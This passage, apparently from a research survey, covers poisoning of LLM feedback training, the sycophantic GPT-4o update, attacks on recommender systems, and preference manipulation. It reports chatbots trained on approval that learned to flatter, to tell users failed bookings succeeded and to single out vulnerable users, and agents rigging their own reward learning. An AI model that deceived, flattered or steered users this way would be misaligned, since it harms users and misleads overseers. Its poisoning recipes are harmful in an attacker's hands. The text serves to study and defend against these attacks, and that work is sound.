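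In some experiments, attacks needed far fewer false ratings than the 80–20 example would suggest. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate reward models, and another in which poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons used for DPO planted a hidden harmful behavior.

### Users who can only write prompts and rate answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests what an attacker with an ordinary account can do using only prompts and ratings. The attacker can't write the answers, so they have to get the model to produce the false statement before they can approve it.

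The attack relies on prompts that make the model give the false statement roughly half the time. The attacker then approves the false answers and rejects the true ones. There would be nothing to approve if the model never gave the false statement, and approval would produce almost no gradient if it always did. These ratings go into training and change the weights that all users share, whereas a false entry in an assistant's memory affects one user.

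Hillel and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They mostly used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. One goal was to make the model believe in animals that don't exist. Afterwards, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option:

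| Training | False option chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Prompts and ratings only | 51% |
| The same, with the later question included in the prompt | 65% |
| Attacker writes the training answers directly | 97% |

With two options, guessing would give 50%, so the simplest version of the attack removed a correct belief without clearly establishing a false one. The better version produced only a modest preference for the falsehood. Controlling the text of the answers had a much larger effect.

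The attack was weaker still on open-ended questions, which are closer to what users ask. An attacker who wrote the training answers got the falsehood into 93% of the model's replies. When the attacker supplied only prompts and ratings, the model reverted to its original answers about animals and financial news in all the smaller experiments, even with 40% of the examples poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its replies contained the falsehood.

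The attack worked better on computer code. Hillel and colleagues used the usual 200 poisoned examples to reward code that leaves out a standard security check, and the model then omitted the check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. They suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing something it knows. This makes sense, since the attacker can only approve what the model already produces.

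Smaller shares of poisoned data also had an effect, at least on multiple-choice questions. For false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time before any attack and 81% of the time after the standard one. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose the false option 73% of the time. The model's answers to these questions were already unreliable before the attack, which probably made them easier to change.

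Hillel and colleagues describe the effects under DPO as comparable, but the DPO figures are much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. A safer conclusion is that the attack works to some degree with both methods, but its effect depends heavily on which one is used.

The strongest attack hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score on a short version of a standard knowledge test fell from 63.2% to 62.9%. A developer who checks only overall scores before releasing an update would probably not notice the attack.

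It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a commercial chatbot. The researchers simulated the feedback and trained a small model directly on the unfiltered ratings. A company could make the attack harder by capping how many ratings it accepts from each account, discarding prompts that ask for odd things, or comparing ratings with the judgments of paid annotators. Two hundred approvals of statements about the same imaginary animal would be easy to spot. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate. But a company that retrains regularly on user feedback gives attackers repeated chances, and an attacker can spread ratings over many accounts. The experiments show that ratings can change what a model states as fact and not just its tone, but 200 should not be treated as an estimate of how many ratings it would take to do this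 to a real product.

### A chatbot that its users' ratings helped to shift

An incident with a real product, involving no attacker, provides evidence that ratings matter. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

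OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The weights on these signals help determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

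Suppose a reward combines user ratings with a main signal. The main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 3 points higher. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has a weight of 1 − w, the candid answer has the higher combined score when w is below 25%. A developer who raises w from 20% to 30% therefore switches the training to reward the flattering answer, even though no user has changed their mind or rated anything dishonestly.

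Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the shift came from the ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI more generally blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. So the episode supports the claim that honest ratings can help shift a deployed model, but it doesn't show how much a given number of ratings changes the model's behavior.

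Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. Measuring user approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to seek approval, since the trial and the model both depend on the same judgments.

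OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The recovery was fast because OpenAI had kept the old weights. More ratings of the same kind would not have restored them, whereas in the one-number learner, honest signals gradually undo an attack.

### The number of poisoned items or their share?

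It matters a great deal to a developer whether an attacker needs a fixed number of false items or a fixed share of the data, because a larger dataset is harder to attack if the attacker needs a fixed share.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* makes the strongest case that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but not on 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed changed little as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Hillel and colleagues likewise found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings.

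The 80–20 example does not contradict this, even though ten times as many honest comparisons required ten times as many flips. Additional honest data make the attack harder only if they bear on the preference being attacked. Suppose the dataset grows from 100 comparisons to 1,000. If the 900 new ones also concern A and B and split 80–20, making the model neutral takes 300 flips instead of 30. If they concern features unrelated to the difference between A and B, they add nothing to the gradient that the attacker has to cancel, and 30 flips are still enough. Similarly, ordinary text adds nothing that an attacker using a hidden trigger phrase has to cancel. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result.

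Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, none of which contained German. Every request for these lists included the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on the lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the model without the German instruction, requested with other names or no name, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

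Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. If a model represents the task three times as strongly as the name, and training keeps its weights as small as possible, the task will account for 90% of the trait and the name for 10%, so mentioning Michael in an unrelated conversation will have little effect. Clean lists without the name rule out the task, so the name must account for the whole trait. The same thing happened when Clarke and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 500 wrongly labeled digits with a white patch in the corner. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised the error rate on other patched digits from 10% to 61%.

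Not all clean data have this effect. General instruction data weakened the transfer, and however much clean data Clarke and colleagues added, the attack with number lists still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. The difference between kinds of clean data also helps to interpret the fine-tuning results in favor of a constant number. Every dataset in those experiments contained equal numbers of poisoned requests with the trigger and harmful requests without it, and each of the latter was followed by a refusal. These examples taught the model to tell the two cases apart. The datasets differed mainly in how much harmless instruction data on other subjects they contained. A constant number is a reasonable summary for that kind of dilution, but it may not hold for others. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the success of its attack on a fine-tuned model followed the percentage of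 poisoned examples, not their number.

None of the experiments with triggers directly tests false ratings about something that honest users also rate. For such beliefs, the arithmetic of comparisons suggests that the number of false ratings matters relative to the number of honest ratings that bear on the same belief, not the size of the whole dataset. A million ratings offer little protection to a belief about an obscure product if only fifty of them concern it. An attacker who wanted to make a chatbot ruder to everyone would have to outweigh ratings from almost every conversation.

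## How far can a recommender's picture of a user be moved, and by whom?

The recommender in the cooking-and-travel example had labels for what each video contained. Many real recommenders have no such labels and learn features from the ratings. In matrix factorization, an older but still widely used method, every user has a vector p and every item a vector q, each a list of d numbers, and the predicted rating is p·q. Training adjusts all the vectors together until the predictions fit the recorded ratings. Nobody decides what the d numbers mean, though one of them may end up tracking something like how violent a film is.

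When a user rates something new, the system can keep the item vectors as they are and recalculate only that user's vector by least squares:

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

The rows of Q are the vectors of the items the user has rated, r is the list of ratings, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets a penalty on long vectors. The matrix in front of r doesn't depend on the ratings, so raising a given rating by one point always moves p by the same amount in the same direction. Suppose ratings run from −2 to 2, λ is 1, and a user has rated two films, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then p is half of r. If the ratings are 2 and −1, p is (1, −0.5), and changing the second rating to 1 moves p to (1, 0.5).

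### What a user can get a system to recommend

Users care about what the system shows them, not about p, so *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) studies whether a user can get a given item recommended by editing old ratings or rating a batch of new items. It also measures how far these ratings must depart from the old ones or, for new items, from the predicted ones. A user's recourse is the share of unseen items that the user can get recommended this way. An item is available if at least one user can get it recommended.

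If the system recommends only the item with the highest predicted rating, the available items are those at the corners of the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the item vectors. Suppose a site has a cooking film at (1, 0), a travel film at (0, 1) and a mixed film at (0.5, 0.5). The mixed film's predicted rating is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both, and the site will never recommend it to anyone. If its vector were (0.6, 0.6), a user with p = (1, 1) would have predicted ratings of 1 for the cooking film, 1 for the travel film and 1.2 for the mixed film, so the site would recommend the mixed film.

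Which items a user can reach also depends on rank, as it did for the learner with several weights. If ratings could take any value, a user who controls d ratings of items with linearly independent vectors could move p anywhere and reach every available item. With fewer ratings, the user can move p only within a lower-dimensional part of the space, such as a line or a plane. If a model stores 512 numbers per user, the user therefore needs 512 ratings of items with linearly independent vectors for full control, and a capped rating scale restricts the user further.

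Dean and colleagues tested this on MovieLens data with about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. With d = 16, they could confirm that about 60% of the films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100. With d = 256 or 512, the figure was about 99%. They tried only one user vector for each film, so some films that failed the test may still be available. The films that failed tended to have fewer ratings and lower average ratings. If the system never recommends them, they will collect few new ratings, which may keep them hidden.

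In a test with 100 users and the 1,000 most-rated films, larger models offered more recourse to users with long histories but less to users with short ones. Smaller models offered more recourse when users could rate only five new films. Rating five random films gave users slightly more control than rating the five with the highest predicted ratings, probably because the top five are similar, so rating them moves p in similar directions.

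### Recommendations with some randomness

Many recommenders choose partly at random so that they can learn about less familiar items. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended the analysis to systems that pick item i with probability

P(i) = e^(βsᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βsⱼ)

where sᵢ is the item's score, usually its predicted rating. A large β means little randomness. (This β is unrelated to the one in DPO.) The maximum reachability of an item for a user is the highest probability of a recommendation that the user can achieve:

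ρ* = max over allowed actions of P(i)

The lift is ρ* divided by the item's probability before the user acts. As β grows, ρ* approaches 1 for items the user can bring to the top and 0 for all others.

These two measures can respond to randomness in opposite ways. Suppose a film trails its only rival by 2 points, and the best the user can do is cut the gap to 1:

| | More random (β = 0.8) | Less random (β = 5) |
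|---|---|---|
| Chance before the user acts | 17% | 0.005% |
| Best achievable chance (ρ*) | 31% | 0.7% |
| Lift | 1.8 | 147 |

Curmei and colleagues found the same pattern on a MovieLens dataset with 6,040 users and 3,706 films. More randomness raised ρ* on average, while less randomness gave a few films a high ρ* and increased the lift.

The same study also compared matrix factorization with a nearest-neighbor recommender, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items. Both were more likely to recommend films with higher average ratings, with rank correlations of 0.87 for matrix factorization and 0.95 for nearest neighbors. When every user acted in the best possible way to get each film recommended, the correlation fell to 0.57 for matrix factorization but only to 0.94 for nearest neighbors. Users of the nearest-neighbor system can therefore do almost nothing about its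 bias toward highly rated films.

A designer can make every item reachable without losing accuracy. In the three-film example, the mixed film's vector has a length of 0.71 and the other two have a length of 1. The designer can give the mixed film a third number, 0.71, and give the other films and all users a third number of 0. Predictions stay the same because every user's third number is 0, but all three film vectors now have length 1, so each film is at a corner. Curmei and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided users can give ratings of any size to at least d + 1 sufficiently varied items.

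They point out that achieving ρ* can require full knowledge of the model, which few viewers have. But an attacker with a good copy of the model could do the calculation. The formula for p doesn't depend on who entered the ratings, so a measure of what users can do with their own profiles also measures what anyone else who can add ratings to those profiles can do.

### Other users' influence

Other people can also change a user's recommendations without changing the user's profile. In matrix factorization, their ratings of a film move its vector q, which changes p·q even if the user's vector p stays the same. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) measures the user's influence and other people's influence separately. Reachability is a user's power over their own recommendations, which the paper extends from one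 round of ratings to several. Stability is the absence of other users' power over those recommendations, measured by how far one other user could shift the probabilities of what the system shows next.

On MovieLens data, matrix factorization gave users more reachability but less stability than a recurrent recommender network, a neural network that processes ratings in sequence. Two models and one dataset can't establish a general trade-off, but one is plausible because a system that responds strongly to a user's own ratings may also respond strongly to other users' ratings. Averages also hide how much pairs of users differed. Under matrix factorization, most pairs had an instability near 0 or near 1, so one user could either barely affect the other's recommendations or change them almost completely.

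Sharma and colleagues conclude that more randomness raises reachability and lowers stability, but their measurements support only the claim about stability. Recommendations became more stable on average as β rose from 0.2 to 6, which reduces randomness. But lift, their measure of reachability, also rose with less randomness. It was at best about 10 at β = 0.8 but on the order of 1,000 for some films at β = 5. The two-film example suggests an explanation, because randomness there raises the best achievable chance while reducing the lift. Lift seems the better measure of control, since a user doesn't choose what appears at random. By that measure, less randomness gives users both more control and more stability, but films they can't bring near the top are almost never recommended.

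### Fake accounts

Someone who wants to promote an item can register accounts and enter false ratings, clicks or purchases, which is called a fake-profile or shilling attack. According to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, attackers typically needed to control more than 1% of a platform's accounts to have a noticeable effect. Their method needs fewer because it promotes the item indirectly, through a second item that suits the intended audience better. The two items appear together in the fake histories, so the recommender learns to associate them.

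In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked recommenders built on language models. These systems turn a user's history into text and ask the model what the user will want next. Item titles are therefore part of the model's input, and a seller can change them. The researchers combined reworded titles with fake accounts amounting to 2% of users. They knew neither the model nor its instructions and saw only 20% of the genuine interactions, but they could send the system a limited number of queries.

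| Test | Fake accounts | Users shown the item before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, Amazon books, top 20 | 10 | 0% | 1.14% |
| Same, fewer accounts | 5 | 0% | 0.38% |
| Mao and colleagues, MovieLens, top 20 | 3 | 5.36% | 6.51% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Amazon beauty products, top 10 | about 800 | 0.0105% | 0.0405% |
| Zhao and colleagues, Steam games, top 10 | about 600 | 0% | 0.0105% |

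The first three rows are for a matrix-factorization recommender. These effects are small in absolute terms. The percentages that Mao and colleagues report for books are all multiples of 1 in 1,050, so 1.14% is probably 12 people. The fourfold increase for beauty products is from about 4 users in 40,000 to about 16. In the MovieLens test, the share of users shown the film without any attack was 5.36% in one set of runs and 5.82% in another, so part of the apparent gain may be noise.

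The attack on books worked with so few accounts partly because each book had few honest interactions. The average book had about 8, while the average film in the MovieLens data had about 233. As with reward models, a few false inputs can outweigh the honest evidence about something obscure.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, changing titles sometimes had an effect even without fake accounts. On data from the book site Goodreads, an existing method that swaps words for synonyms put unpopular books into the top 50 recommendations for 0.059% of users, up from none, but no attack got them into the top 10.

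Neither team attacked a live platform. Mao and colleagues note that a real attacker would also have to get past registration limits, bot detection and other fraud checks. Their attack relies on data from the same platform or a closely related one.

### False entries in a real person's history

In a profile pollution attack, the attacker alters the histories of real users. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) defines the task as replacing a few interactions in some users' histories so that the retrained recommender shows a chosen item as often as possible. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that early versions, which inserted random popular items, had little effect. Later versions use the model's gradients to choose better items, but these items often don't fit the rest of the user's history, which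 makes the attack easy to detect. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack on AI agents in which the attacker uses a platform's like-based recommendations to amplify the false signals.

For matrix factorization, we can work out how much protection a long history gives. Suppose a viewer has given n cooking films with the vector (1, 0) a rating of 1, and λ is 1. The first number in p is then n/(n+1). If an intruder adds k ratings of −1 for similar films, it becomes

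(n − k)/(n + k + 1)

and reaches zero when k = n. Erasing a preference built on 10 ratings takes 10 false ones, and erasing one built on 1,000 takes 1,000. This recommender resembles the learner that keeps a plain average, while one that gives more weight to recent behavior would be closer to the constant-step learner.

### How quickly a live platform adapts

TikTok doesn't publish its update rule, so researchers study its feed with automated accounts. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, had accounts search for a topic and watch 25 videos about it. The accounts then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The topic made up 38% to 44.5% of the 200 videos, compared with 1.5% to 8.5% for accounts that skipped everything.

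The researchers then tried to reverse this. In a test with cooking videos, the topic made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the level for new accounts. Pressing "Not Interested" was more effective than skipping in 10 of 15 further runs, but users have to open the share menu or hold down on the video to find the button.

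After 200 videos of showing disinterest, some accounts started watching the topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than one that continued to show disinterest:

| Topic | Feed without interest | Feed after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
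| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

These relapses show that renewed watching can steer a feed back to an old interest, but they are not evidence that the interest returns by itself. "Not Interested" seems to have a longer-lasting effect than skipping, although five runs per topic are too few to estimate precise rates.

The researchers also used a form of history injection, sending TikTok records of views that had never taken place to give several accounts the same past. In a check with cooking videos, the feeds of the accounts with false records contained about as much cooking as the original account's. This shows that the feed responded to false records as it did to real viewing. It doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a stranger's account, because the researchers owned all of these accounts.

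Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how soon the feed responds to a user's behavior. Their accounts rewatched and liked every video that matched an assigned interest and followed its creator. TikTok began to show markedly more matching videos after an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Over the whole run, matching videos made up 67% of the feed for gaming and 52% for food. When accounts had both interests, gaming took up about 49% of the later feed and food only 18%, even though the accounts treated the two alike. The time it takes to steer a real platform's feed therefore depends on the target interest as well as the user's effort, perhaps because some interests have more suitable videos than others.

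These numbers may soon be out of date. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier experiments after more than three years and found that many of the results no longer held. Watching had replaced following a creator as the action with the strongest effect. TikTok's own records also suggested that it sometimes ignored the automated accounts' likes and follows. Choosing a different metric could completely change the findings. Automated accounts are also simpler than people, since they pursue one or two fixed interests while a person's tastes may change along with the feed.

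### When users organize

Ordinary users can also coordinate to steer a recommender. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024) studies fans who want more people to hear a little-known artist. They place one of the artist's songs at chosen points in playlists they already control, and the streaming service later trains on those playlists. The paper tested this strategy on a recommender model that a major streaming platform had made public. Groups controlling less than 0.01% of the training data could get their song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about as often in the data, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the paper.

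Recommendations of other songs stayed largely the same, which the paper gives as a reason not to regard such action as necessarily adversarial. This can't be the only test, because a fake-profile attack that puts a book into 1% of users' lists also leaves most recommendations unchanged. A more important difference is that the fans are real listeners who like the song, while fake accounts contain preferences that nobody has. This difference can't be detected from the playlists alone, since a record label that paid the same people to add the same song would produce identical training data.

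## What if the preferences being learned can themselves be steered?

The learners so far estimated preferences that stood still. But what a recommender shows people can also change what they like. Two states then move together, the user's preference p and the system's estimate x:

p′ = g(p, what the system shows)

x′ = f(x, how the user reacts)

What the system shows depends on x, and how the user reacts depends on p, so each state affects the other.

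Suppose p is a viewer's taste in political videos, from −1 for calm to 1 for angry. Each video moves her taste 5% of the way toward itself, and her reactions reveal her current taste to the one-number learner with h = 0.1. Her taste and the estimate both start at 0.2. If the site shows her only the angriest videos, after 100 of them her taste is 0.995 and the estimate is 0.991. An auditor who compared the estimate with her behavior would find it almost perfect, but it is correct only because the site changed her taste.

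Correct beliefs about changed preferences are also the normal outcome in a more realistic model. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyzed a bandit recommender that assumes fixed tastes while its recommendations pull those tastes along. It shows an item with features w with probability proportional to e^(a w·x), so a large a means that it mostly shows whatever scores highest. The user's preference moves toward each item shown, in steps that shrink over time. If the two states settle, they settle where

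x = p = the average of the items, weighted by how often the system shows them

The recommender therefore ends up with an accurate estimate even though it wrongly assumes that tastes are fixed. The user's final taste depends on a. With two opposite items, at −1 and 1, the condition becomes x = tanh(ax). If a is at most 1, the only solution is 0, and every user ends up neutral. If a is 2, there are also solutions near −0.96 and 0.96, and any small departure from 0 grows until the user reaches one of them. In a simulation with three items, Lankireddy and colleagues found that users who started with different tastes all ended up with the same taste when a was 7, but with different tastes when a was 8.

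Showing items at random doesn't leave people alone either. With a = 0, everyone's taste drifts to the plain average of the catalog.

People's choices can also change because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proved that an observer who knows only that a person's average regret shrinks toward zero can learn the person's best option but not how much they value the others.

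### Drifting toward what one already likes

People don't always move toward what they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that users drift toward content they like and away from content they dislike. As in matrix factorization, the rating that a user with preferences p gives an item q is p·q, but here p and q both have length 1, so ratings lie between −1 and 1. After seeing the item, the user's preference becomes

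p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to length 1. A positive rating pulls p toward q, and a negative one pushes it away.

This makes pleasing one user nearly trivial. If a site keeps showing the same item and the user likes it even slightly, each showing divides the tangent of the angle between p and q by 1 + η. If η is 0.1 and the angle starts at 80°, the first rating is 0.17. After 20 showings the angle is 40° and the rating 0.76, and after 50 the rating is above 0.99. The ratings fall short of a perfect score every time by about 13 points in total, however long the site continues. If the site doesn't know what the user likes, it can try one of two contrasting items for a while and switch if the reactions are negative. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a recommender found what someone originally wanted. Users who start near the same item also become alike, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode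 collapse.

Their next goal is to keep p close to its starting value p₀. Repeating the most similar item fails because p drifts to that item. A random mix of items can do better. On average, the mix multiplies p by I + ηΣ, where Σ is the average of qqᵀ over the items shown. Repeated multiplication turns p toward the direction that Σ stretches most, so the designer chooses a mix for which that direction is p₀.

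For example, a user could be shown two items, one 30° to either side of p₀, each half the time. Σ then scales the direction of p₀ by 0.75 and the perpendicular direction by 0.25, so drift away from p₀ dies out. If the items are instead 60° to either side, the two factors swap and the user moves away from p₀. Once the user has moved more than 30° toward one of these items, they dislike the other, and showing it adds to the drift. Keeping preferences fixed therefore requires a catalog with items fairly close to the user's existing taste.

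The site also gets lower ratings this way, because the items at 30° earn about 0.87, while a single repeated item would eventually earn nearly 1. The designer has to know p₀, but every recommendation made to discover it also changes p. The guarantee depends on people becoming less impressionable over time, because with a constant η the preference keeps wobbling. Dean and Morgenstern didn't test the model on real users, and they point out that boredom has the opposite effect to the one they model, making people like repeated content less.

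### Treating the user as the system under control

The question of which states are reachable now applies to the person as well as the learner. Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2024), in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control*, showed that many adaptive agents are locally controllable, meaning that a controller can move them to any nearby state in one step. Under strong local controllability, "nearby" means within a fixed radius ρ. In the weak version, the radius is ρ times the distance to the edge of the state space, so it shrinks near the edge.

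The viewer of political videos is an example of the weak version, with ρ = 0.05. If her taste is 0.9, one video can move it anywhere from 0.805 to 0.905. The site can therefore move her taste by at least 0.005 in either direction, which is 5% of its distance from the edge at 1.

Brown and colleagues prove that a controller who knows the update rule can do almost as well over T rounds as if the agent had stayed in the best single state. If the controller's loss is a convex function of the agent's state, the total shortfall grows only with √T. The result covers some games against opponents who learn by gradient descent, and users whose choices from a menu depend on their past choices. For shoppers whose purchases depend on what they have at home, Brown and colleagues prove a weaker bound, but the average shortfall per round still shrinks toward zero. In one version of the menu problem, where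 each menu shows k of n items, the user's interest in any item must never fall below (k−1)/(n−1) of the maximum, or about 2% for menus of 3 from 100 items.

"Best" here means best for the controller, so the theorem applies whether a site's operators want its users well informed or addicted. It does not cover every kind of interference. If outside events can push a weakly controllable agent toward the edge faster than the controller can undo it, the guarantee can fail even when the total disturbance is small.

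### When a system steers its own learning

A recommender that serves whatever tastes its users end up with can affect its own goal by changing those tastes. Armstrong and colleagues, whose child chose a career by choosing which parent to ask, defined this problem formally. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the agent's actions and observations. They define two desirable properties:

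- A process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function, averaged over possible histories, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
- A process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to possible environments μ in such a way that P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summing over all environments. The agent's actions can then reveal the correct goal but can't change it.

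Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other. The child expects an even mixture of the two goals whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents would have disagreed, the child's choice of parent determines the career, so no fact about the world fixes the goal in advance.

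A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose again that the mother will certainly say banker, worth 10, and the father doctor, worth 1. Now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is correct:

| Parent asked | Score as a banker | Score as a doctor | Goal the child then adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

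Asking the father is better by either standard. But the agent counts only the score under the goal it ends up with, which is 9 if it asks the mother and 1 if it asks the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. They also prove that any riggable process leads to one under some relabeling of the reward functions.

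Unriggable processes can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent swaps because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected rewards, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. But the equivalent process may assign odd goals, such as one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

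An agent may also avoid learning which goal is correct. In a small simulated grid, an agent could ask its parents whether to pursue the goal of a doctor or a banker. Both parents would have said doctor, but an agent that asked neither stayed evenly split between the two goals and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct goal.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. If an agent must follow the instructions someone *would have written* had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own. But this requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A recommender that tracks changing tastes is clearly riggable because its expected final goal depends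 on what it shows users.

### Experiments with systems trained on engagement and approval

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested whether a recommender would use this kind of power over simulated users. They compared a myopic recommender, trained to maximize immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a longer period. They also trained a third, which got credit for choices that suited the users' initial tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. These were the total scores:

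| Recommender | Engagement | Same choices judged by initial tastes | Judged by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with credit for other tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender shifted users toward tastes that made their choices more predictable, which raised engagement. Judged by their original tastes, what they ended up choosing had no value. The third recommender largely avoided this, but its engagement was 30% lower, a large loss for a business. The researchers deliberately built an environment in which shifting users' tastes would increase engagement, so the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such a strategy, but not that it usually will.

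A real company can't observe tastes directly, so it would have to estimate them from past clicks. When Carroll and colleagues did this, they overestimated the long-term recommender's score by users' initial tastes, getting 1.28 instead of −0.08. Its estimated score was still well below the third recommender's.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell people that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of the simulated users in therapy-like conversations rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify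 them from cues in their background descriptions and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly.

The countermeasures only partly worked. Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but harmful behavior persisted even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored no differently from the original on the standard tests.

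These experiments are two years old and used small models. They also don't show lasting changes of taste, because most of the simulated users only rewarded bad answers. The closest case was a set of conversations in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, made training unstable and did not make the behavior much worse.

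The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 was a real case of training on approval, but it didn't show that the chatbot changed what its users wanted.

### Which preferences should count?

To call a change in someone's preferences harmful, one has to judge it by some set of preferences, and the old and new ones may disagree. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight possible standards and found a serious flaw in each:

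| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| Those the user has at the end | Rewards any influence the user later approves of |
| Those the user had at the start | Can lock them in, or make the user miserable |
| Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the user develop beyond them |
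| Those of each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | Limits the system's abilities and still allows clickbait |
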